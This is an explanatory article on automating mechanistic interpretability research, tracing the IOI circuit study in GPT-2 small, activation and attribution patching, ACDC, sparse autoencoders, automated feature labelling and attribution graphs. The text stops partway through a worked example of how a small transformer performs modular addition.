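# Automating interpretability research: what machines can discover inside AI models, and what is lost when people stop proposing the hypotheses

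## How a network is explained, and which steps can be automated

Interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. So even the people who built a language model usually cannot point to the computation behind a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that computation by finding the parts of a network that matter to some behaviour and working out what each part does.

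Until a few years ago, researchers did nearly all of this by hand. They picked a behaviour, guessed what some part of the network was doing and built experiments to test the guess. Search algorithms now do some of this work, and language models do more of it, including designing the experiments. How much trust the results deserve depends a good deal on which step was automated. The steps are easiest to see by following one study from start to finish.

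### The parts of a transformer

GPT-style language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Between input and output, each token has its own long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

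Attention heads and MLP layers add to the sum. An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives each earlier token a weight and adds some of what it reads there to the sum at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the sum, with a strength that depends on what it reads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A component is any part that researchers can study alone, such as a neuron, a head or an MLP layer.

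Most components of a network do not stand for a single idea. Neurons and attention heads both tend to respond to several unrelated things, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activity. This works if only a few concepts are active at once. A feature is such a direction, or a single unit, that researchers take to stand for one concept. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list.

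A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Localisation means finding the members of a circuit, and explanation means saying what they do. A study can localise a circuit but fail to explain it.

### One study from start to finish

A circuit study has roughly six steps: choosing a behaviour, localising the components behind it, proposing what they do, testing the proposal by intervening on them, stating the resulting explanation and, if possible, using it for something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known example. It studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. One prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The task is narrow and easy to score, and it has an obvious solution, which is to collect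 the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

To localise the components, researchers rely mostly on activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. Take the store sentence as the clean prompt. For the counterfactual prompt, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Run the model on both and save the activity. Then run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with what that head produced on the counterfactual. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the logit difference (Mary minus John) is +3 on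 the clean prompt, −3 on the counterfactual and 0 after the patch. The two prompts lie 6 apart and the patch moved the model 3 of those 6:

(3 − 0) / (3 − (−3)) = 3/6 = 0.5

The head carries half of the effect. A sweep repeats this for every head and ranks them.

The same calculation also works in the opposite direction, which is how Zhang and Nanda (2023) define it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They copy a clean activation into the counterfactual run and measure how much of the right behaviour returns. With the numbers above the answer would again be half, but in real networks the two directions often give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that breaking a component in the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring it in the counterfactual run tests whether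 it is enough. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the job takes both, breaking either one disrupts the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping the repeated name reveals components that track which name is which, but not components that only register that some name is due.

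Even on a task as small as IOI, single-head sweeps can miss heads that matter. Zhang and Nanda's sweeps, which measured logit difference, found only one of the three heads that write the answer. Wang and colleagues had used a finer version, path patching, which changes what one head sends to one chosen destination and holds the other heads fixed. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that had a strong direct effect on the right answer. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, so the researchers hypothesized that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed the internal representations of names through each head's copying weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. They named these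 heads Name Movers.

Wang and colleagues next asked what steers the Name Movers towards Mary. Path patching pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, which turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated subject. These depend on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate Token Heads detect it directly, while Induction Heads rely on Previous Token Heads, which record what came one token earlier. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, push against the correct answer. The researchers guessed that these heads hedge against confident mistakes.

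### The heads that nobody had predicted

Several groups contained more than one head doing similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any others. They knocked out all three Name Movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, instead of collapsing as expected. They repeated path patching with the three heads still knocked out, found other heads now writing the answer, and added the eight strongest to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. That brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven groups. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers. The other four behave in different ways, and one of them copies the wrong name.

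Researchers still disagree about what the backup heads are doing. Wang and colleagues suspected that they result from dropout, a training practice that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the repair to different heads, the Negative Name Movers. These lower the model's score for a name that earlier heads have made likely, so they lower it less once the Name Movers are removed. The backup heads themselves work by some other mechanism. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backups deliberately, by removing the primary heads first and then looking for whatever carries out the repair.

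Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on when a head is knocked out. They reduced an upstream signal in measured steps instead of deleting it. Of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach, seven changed their contribution linearly, and all seven already opposed the signal in the undamaged model. On this account, knocking out a head removes an opposing effect that was there all along. The other three heads do not fit, and most of the evidence comes from a true/false task in other models, so the older reading has not been ruled out. Either way, a method that scores heads one at a time on an intact model will undervalue components that have a backup, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the open problems of automated circuit search.

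Wang and colleagues then tested whether their circuit accounted for the model's behaviour by knocking out every head outside it, at every position, and measuring what remained. This measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when the rest of the model is switched off or replaced. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the original 3.56, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. The explanation covers only attention heads. The MLP layers, which the model needs for the task, stayed in place throughout. The researchers also report skipping some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time, which is a fair indication of how laborious this work is.

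### What each way of working hands over

Sharkey and colleagues describe the middle of such a study as a loop in which researchers form a hunch about a component, design an experiment to test it, revise the hunch and try again. The published paper usually shows only the final version. Researchers can automate the loop, the localisation before it, or just the writing of the description. The table shows the usual division of labour.

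| Step | Manual analysis | Search pipeline | One-pass automatic labelling | Interpretability agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the behaviour | Researcher | Researcher; in feature searches, nobody | Researcher; in feature labelling, nobody | Researcher |
| Localise the components | Researcher, with patching | Algorithm | Already done | Usually already done |
| Propose what they do | Researcher | Nobody | Language model | Language model |
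| Design the tests | Researcher | Researcher, as one fixed score | Researcher, in advance | Language model |
| State the explanation | Researcher | Nobody, unless someone adds one later | Language model | Language model |

Using the explanation remains a human decision in all four.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one system in both a one-pass and an agent version, which makes the difference between the last two columns easy to see. Each version starts from a list of components already known to belong to a circuit. In the one-pass version, a language model receives the results of a fixed set of experiments and writes a description of each component, without being able to request more experiments. In the agent version, the same language model works in rounds. It reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could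 explain them, and requests new experiments, often on prompts it writes itself. For example, to test whether one head in the IOI circuit responds specifically to people, the agent wrote a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client.

The term "automated interpretability" covers two different situations. In a search pipeline, an algorithm optimises a score, such as how well a subset of heads reproduces the model's output, and returns the subset. Neither a person nor a machine has offered a hypothesis about what the heads do. In labelling and agent work, a machine writes the hypothesis in words. A machine-written label can be fluent and false. A search result can't misdescribe a component, because it contains no description, but it may fit badly or fit for a bad reason.

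Human ideas shape a circuit search even when nobody proposes a hypothesis about the components. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, people define the task. They also choose the prompts, the counterfactuals and the kind of component that can count as part of the circuit. If Wang and colleagues had left localisation to an algorithm, it would still have been looking for attention heads that tell Mary from John.

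### Four tests of a finding

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The complaint and its remedies apply whether a person or a machine wrote the hypothesis. A finding holds up if it survives intervention, works on new inputs, beats a control or a rival explanation, and can be reproduced by others.

An intervention is most informative when the explanation predicts which way the model's output should move. Wang and colleagues proposed that the S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. They took the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong and patched them into the normal run. Reversing both signals moved the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost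 as strongly as it had favored the right one. Reversing only the position signal moved it to −0.99. A sum of the two effects, with position counting for more than twice as much as the name, matched the results across all conditions with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference.

New inputs are a harder test, because an explanation can fit only the prompts that produced it. If GPT-2 small picks out Mary by detecting that John occurs twice, then mentioning Mary twice as well should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. This was their only practical use of the circuit, and they concede that someone could have found such sentences without it. Labels that sound general may also fail on new inputs. Earlier researchers had called one head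 in another small model, Pythia-160M, a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 samples of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

The number of inputs matters as well as their novelty. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied claims of the form "some set of at most this many heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts". Researchers usually estimate the percentage on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate is above the threshold. With batches of 100 prompts, this method accepted claims that fell half a percentage point short 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts it still did so 16% of the time. Claims far from the threshold take many fewer prompts to settle, so the problem mainly affects claims close to it. But a search that returns the smallest circuit to clear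 a threshold will tend to produce claims that are close to it.

A control shows what the same evidence would look like if the explanation were wrong. In the experiment with the extra sentence, Wang and colleagues also tried a version that mentioned John again instead of Mary, and errors fell to 0.4%, so the added text alone was not the cause. They also compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that had no backup or negative heads and fewer heads in some other groups. The smaller circuit came closer to the full model, within 0.1 of its logit difference, so a test of faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete account. The smaller circuit's flaw showed only when the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model and compared what was left, a test they call completeness. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they removed random sets or whole groups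 of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. The worst of these left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, 87% of the original logit difference, so the IOI circuit is an imperfect answer key for automated methods.

Reproduction can mean that another team repeats the analysis on the same model, or that the finding reappears when someone trains the model again. Zhang and Nanda's sweeps partly achieved the first. Every head they detected was already in the published circuit, but they missed many of its heads. He and colleagues tested the second by measuring the smallest set of heads whose patched outputs are enough to switch the answer on more than 90% of IOI prompts. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while five models of the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, need two each. In ten training runs of Pythia-160M, all 91 to 99% accurate on the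 task, one head is enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest set they found has five heads. A correct account of one network is therefore weak evidence about another with the same architecture, so someone has to repeat at least part of the analysis for every new model. These differences don't refute what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

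## The case for searching without a hypothesis

People who favour search argue that models have too many parts to examine by hand. A researcher could study the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small one by one, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 connections between the model's components. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. OpenAI, where they worked, argued that people cannot inspect neurons by hand in networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, while a method that relies on language models should improve as the models do.

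People also tend to look for what they can already imagine. Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks often solve problems in ways people do not. One small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, using Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Some image models identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A search that ranks every part by its effect might catch this reliance on fingers, which a researcher testing for fins would have missed.

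Finally, researchers can grow attached to their own explanations, whereas an algorithm applies the same test to every connection. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) compared their search with an eight-head circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand, which a small model uses to complete the documentation of Python functions. The search returned five of the eight heads. Of the other three, two do not matter on the documentation prompts, and one is a supporting head that the search missed at the setting shown. The search also returned a head from outside the eight, which the original researchers later added because it improved the circuit's performance.

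Few people who build these methods think that search makes explanation unnecessary. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) describes the technique as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check with more rigorous experiments. On this view, flagging some unimportant components does little harm, because later experiments will rule them out. Missing an important component is much worse, since nobody may look at it again.

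### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output from the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, researchers can change one component's contribution to another's input without changing the rest of that input.

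The search needs a set of prompts that produce the behaviour, a matching set of counterfactual prompts and a threshold, τ. It then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save all the activity.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input, visiting each component's incoming edges in turn.
3. At each edge, replace the activity that passes along it with the saved counterfactual activity. Keep all earlier removals in place.
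4. Measure how far the output has shifted. If the shift is below the threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The usual measure of the shift is KL divergence, which gives the distance between two sets of next-token probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. If G is the full model and H is what remains of it so far, the search removes an edge when

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

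The best-known result is on a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. The counterfactual prompts use a start year ending in 01, which gives the model no reason to avoid low numbers. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in the published circuit. They make up about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' encoding of that circuit and include all five of its component types. The earlier researchers had also worked out what the parts do, for example by showing that some late components raise the scores of years after 17.

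ACDC has also helped with a behaviour that nobody had yet explained. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 small continues with "he". A team ran ACDC on this behaviour and found that the component with the most incoming connections was MLP layer 7 at the word "is". Few people would have looked there first, because "is" doesn't indicate gender. The team then checked attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model and did more patching experiments, which supported the route through "is".

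The main drawback is that the search is slow, because it runs the model separately for every edge. In GPT-2 small, the search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. A larger model has more edges, and each run takes longer.

### Estimating the effect instead of measuring it

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating what each patch would do. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's score changes as each number inside the model changes. A single backward pass, the same procedure that engineers use in training, yields the gradient for every component at once. For a component with activity a, the estimate is

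effect ≈ (counterfactual activity − clean activity) · gradient of the score at the clean activity

The dot means multiplying each number in the first list by the matching number in the second and adding the results. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (5, 0) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3). The change is (3, −1) and the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4) + (−1) × 0.3 = −1.5, so patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 1.5. Nanda's original version takes the change from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one, and the gradient at the counterfactual activity.

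Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda calculates that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching uses about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch coarsely first and look closely only at the parts that mattered.

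Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, sorted the edges by the size of the estimate and kept the top ones, a method they called edge attribution patching. They compared it with ACDC by measuring how well each method separated the edges of circuits found by hand from all other edges. The measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random guessing. Edge attribution patching, which takes less compute than ACDC, scored higher on two of the three tasks.

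This is odd, because the estimates were poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and overstated their size about twofold. The formula assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activity moves from its clean to its counterfactual value. For the edges with the largest errors, the score followed a curve, and the initial slope overstated the change. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for judging results. They got better results by using the estimate to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses the estimate as a filter before real patching. It also corrects two kinds of error that make important components look unimportant, and gives a way to bound the probability that any such errors remain.

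A gradient can also be zero at the clean activity even if a larger change would alter the output. With KL divergence this happens at every edge. The unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is flat in every direction. Hanna and colleagues deal with this by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averaging. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

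(counterfactual output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) × Σ (gradient at v's input, at step k)

where k runs from 1 to m. At each step, the model receives a blend of the two prompts, made by mixing the lists of numbers that encode their tokens. The first blend is mostly counterfactual and the last is the clean prompt itself. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so their method costs about five times as much as the single-gradient version, but the cost still does not grow with the number of edges.

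On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the averaged version found circuits at least as faithful as those from the single gradient. The gap was widest on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where the single-gradient circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because the single-gradient method underestimated the importance of the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which the task needs. But on IOI, both versions levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 80%.

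In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues describe localisation as increasingly automated, thanks to ACDC and the two edge-attribution methods, and explanation as still largely manual. Researchers now use ACDC mostly as a baseline for faster methods. They are still fixing errors in the gradient estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which adds a term for the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores.

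### When two edges do the same job

Redundancy causes trouble for all of these methods, and a model with three edges is enough to show why. Suppose edges A, B and C each carry a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. A and B carry the same information, and either one is enough. C does a separate job. The model's score is

score = 2 × min(1, a + b) + c

so the full model scores 2 + 1 = 3. Set the threshold at 0.5 and visit the edges in alphabetical order, removing an edge if the score shifts by less than that.

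| Edge visited | Score before | Score with the edge replaced | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | Kept |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | Kept |

Replacing A changes nothing, because B still supplies the signal, so the search removes A. B then looks essential, which leaves a circuit of B and C. If the search visits B before A, it removes B and keeps A instead. Both circuits score 3, the same as the full model, so a faithfulness test cannot distinguish them or show that either is missing an edge.

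Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two redundant heads and got the same result. ACDC pruned the first head it visited and kept the other. By default, the algorithm visits higher-numbered heads first within a layer, so the choice between two redundant heads can depend on how engineers happened to number them. On another task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by reversing this order.

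In the three-edge example, plain attribution patching does worse. With a and b both at 1, their sum is already past the point where more signal helps, so a small change to either has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the method discards both edges, leaving a circuit that contains only C and scores 1. Integrated gradients would keep all three edges, provided a and b fade at the same rate as the prompts blend. At the first two of the five steps, a + b is 0.4 and then 0.8, and the gradient for each edge is 2. At the other three steps, the gradient is 0. The average is 0.8, so A and B each get a score of −0.8, close to C's score of −1.

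Real models contain this kind of redundancy, such as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit. A search that drops one of two interchangeable heads makes the error that Nanda considers more serious, and readers can't detect it from the output.

### Finding features without naming them first

So far, the search has been over heads and layers, many of which respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder searches for better units. It takes a model's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it in terms of a much longer list of features, f, most of which are zero. In its simplest form it has two equations:

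f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. It computes a strength for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to give a reconstruction, x̂. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts both tables of weights (W) and both sets of offsets (b) to reduce the loss:

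loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i

The first term is the squared distance between the activity and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with a squared error of 0.5, made from two features of strengths 3 and 1, has a loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. A closer one with a squared error of 0.1, made from many features whose strengths add up to 12, has a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.3. Training therefore favours the rougher reconstruction with fewer features. Researchers also have to control the length of each direction, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction in proportion.

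Neither equation specifies which concepts to find. Researchers choose the text, the number of features and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the autoencoder learns the features during training. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing. Many current autoencoders replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. For example, the main autoencoders in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) allow an average of 160 active features per token.

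### Labelling features automatically

A trained autoencoder gives researchers thousands or millions of features, identified only by number. Automated labelling builds on a method that Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023. First, GPT-4 reads passages of text, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given only that explanation and some text, GPT-4 simulates the neuron by predicting its activity on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

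More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI also pointed out that the explanations cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does, so even a high score leaves that unknown. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

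Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that it also emphasizes the wrong thing. A typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so a good label should above all help a reader tell active passages from inactive ones. They introduced several tests that need less compute, two of which have become common.

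In detection, a language model acting as scorer reads a feature's label and a mix of passages, then picks the passages that activate the feature. One feature's label described movement or change, often a return or reversal. Given this label, the scorer should pick "were forced to retreat" and reject a passage about frozen pizzas. In fuzzing, each passage has certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. The two tests catch different mistakes. A label that names the right word but omits its context can do well on fuzzing, since the scorer only has to find the word. It will do worse on detection if the word is common, because many passages contain the word without activating the feature.

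Paulo and colleagues had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a label for each feature from 40 short passages. They put the cost at $200 for a million features. Labels written from only the passages that activate a feature most strongly are often precise but too narrow, while labels written from the full range of activations can be too vague to be useful. Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's writing. One had no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but turning it up made the model write words about reputation. For such features, the researchers added a test that measures how much better a scorer can predict the label from text the model writes with the intervention than from text it writes without it.

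Simulation, detection and fuzzing were all still in use in July 2026. That month, van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores depended more on choices such as which text to sample than on the choice of autoencoder.

### Joining features into a traced computation

A list of labelled features does not show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to fill this gap. Their work at Anthropic replaces the autoencoder with a transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activity that it receives, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the layer's own neurons. In their version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and all later ones. The predicted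 output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features in every layer up to and including it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

Here a(ℓ′) is the list of feature strengths at layer ℓ′. Replacing all the MLP layers with these predictions gives a replacement model. On a varied set of prompts, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

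That is not close enough for tracing a particular answer, so the researchers make two further changes for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as separate "error" nodes, and they freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The outputs then match exactly, and each feature receives a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

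edge(s→t) = activity of s × weight from s to t

and all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Attribution patching treats the original model as linear when it is not. Here the sum is exact, but only for the replacement, which may reach the same answer by a different route. The researchers therefore test their conclusions by changing features in the original model and checking that the effects match the graph.

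The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth but reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph contains three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG".

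A less obvious result is that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a way few people do. For 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. Earlier studies had found similar parallel shortcuts in other models.

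Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. On the IOI task, such a graph could show "Mary" moving to the output, but it would leave out how the S-Inhibition Heads steered attention away from "John".

A person also has to make sense of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. They grouped related features by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. Language models have since taken over some of this work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026), a language model reads the feature descriptions and forms the groups. On 100 questions that required an intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97. The same study automatically annotated graphs for 200 prompts from Wikipedia and had a language model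 flag the ones worth a person's time, which brings the method closer to a search that nobody directs. Researchers outside Anthropic can use *circuit-tracer*, a public library for open-weight models announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It builds and displays the graphs, and lets users set features to chosen values to see what changes.

### What people still decide

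The choices people make before a search can change what it finds. When searching for a circuit, they usually pick a narrow behaviour with a clear right answer, because searching with a vague one would return a mixture of circuits. The prompts can be narrow too. Conmy and colleagues' IOI search used 50 sentences, all from one of Wang and colleagues' templates. People searching for features don't have to pick a behaviour, but they still have to choose the text. Paulo and colleagues ran an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer on ten million tokens from one web collection, and 15% of the features never activated. On a collection closer to the model's training data, only 1% never activated.

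The choice of counterfactual can determine whether a search works. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a small list-reversing transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The search had an AUC of 0.20, worse than chance, when it replaced activity with activity from another input, but it recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros instead. On IOI, using activity from other prompts worked better, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.54 for zeros. Without a known answer, a researcher would have had little way to tell which setting to trust. Zhang and Nanda observed that the field has little consensus on such choices.

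The metric also determines what counts as part of a circuit. When Conmy and colleagues scored the IOI search by logit difference instead of KL divergence, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. One reason is the Negative Name Movers, heads that push against the right answer. Removing them increases the logit difference, so a search that keeps the logit difference high will discard them at any threshold. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model, whether or not it helps the right answer, but even with KL divergence the search found these heads only at a very low threshold.

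The threshold determines how much ACDC returns, and there is no rule for setting it. At 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads for IOI, all from the published circuit. At about 0.004, it returned 443 edges, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. These might be real parts of the mechanism that people missed or just noise, and the search alone can't distinguish the two.

People also choose the units that a search can return. In the Python model, one attention head does two different jobs at two positions in the prompt. The researchers who analysed it by hand noticed this because they had looked at each position separately. ACDC had treated the head as a single unit to save time, so its output could not have revealed the second job.

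## The case for starting from a human hypothesis

The case for starting from a hypothesis is that an experiment can show it to be false. If a researcher claims that an attention head copies the name it attends to, an experiment can refute the claim by showing that the head outputs a different name. By contrast, a circuit search such as ACDC will return a set of connections at almost any threshold, and a sparse autoencoder will produce features from whatever activity it receives.

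In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) took this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement about the world must be open to refutation. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. When other researchers replaced the models' trained weights with random ones, many saliency methods gave almost the same maps. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. They seemed reasonable because people notice edges too, but they could hardly be showing what the models had learned.

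Circuits found by search can also fail a faithfulness test, but the search doesn't explain what their parts do, which leaves little for further experiments to contradict. Leavitt and Morcos accept tools that help researchers form a hunch, as long as someone then turns the hunch into a falsifiable claim.

### How a small network adds

A study of modular addition shows how much a hypothesis can add to a list of a network's parts. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. A search over heads and layers would have revealed little, because the network has only four attention heads and one MLP layer. The researchers noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased, and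 inferred that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating.

A clock face works the same way. Each hour is 30°, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and three hours is a turn of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network can do this by storing each angle as a cosine and a sine and combining them with two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

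sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. This gives

cos(390°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(390°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Here 1 o'clock scores cos 0° = 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.87, and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

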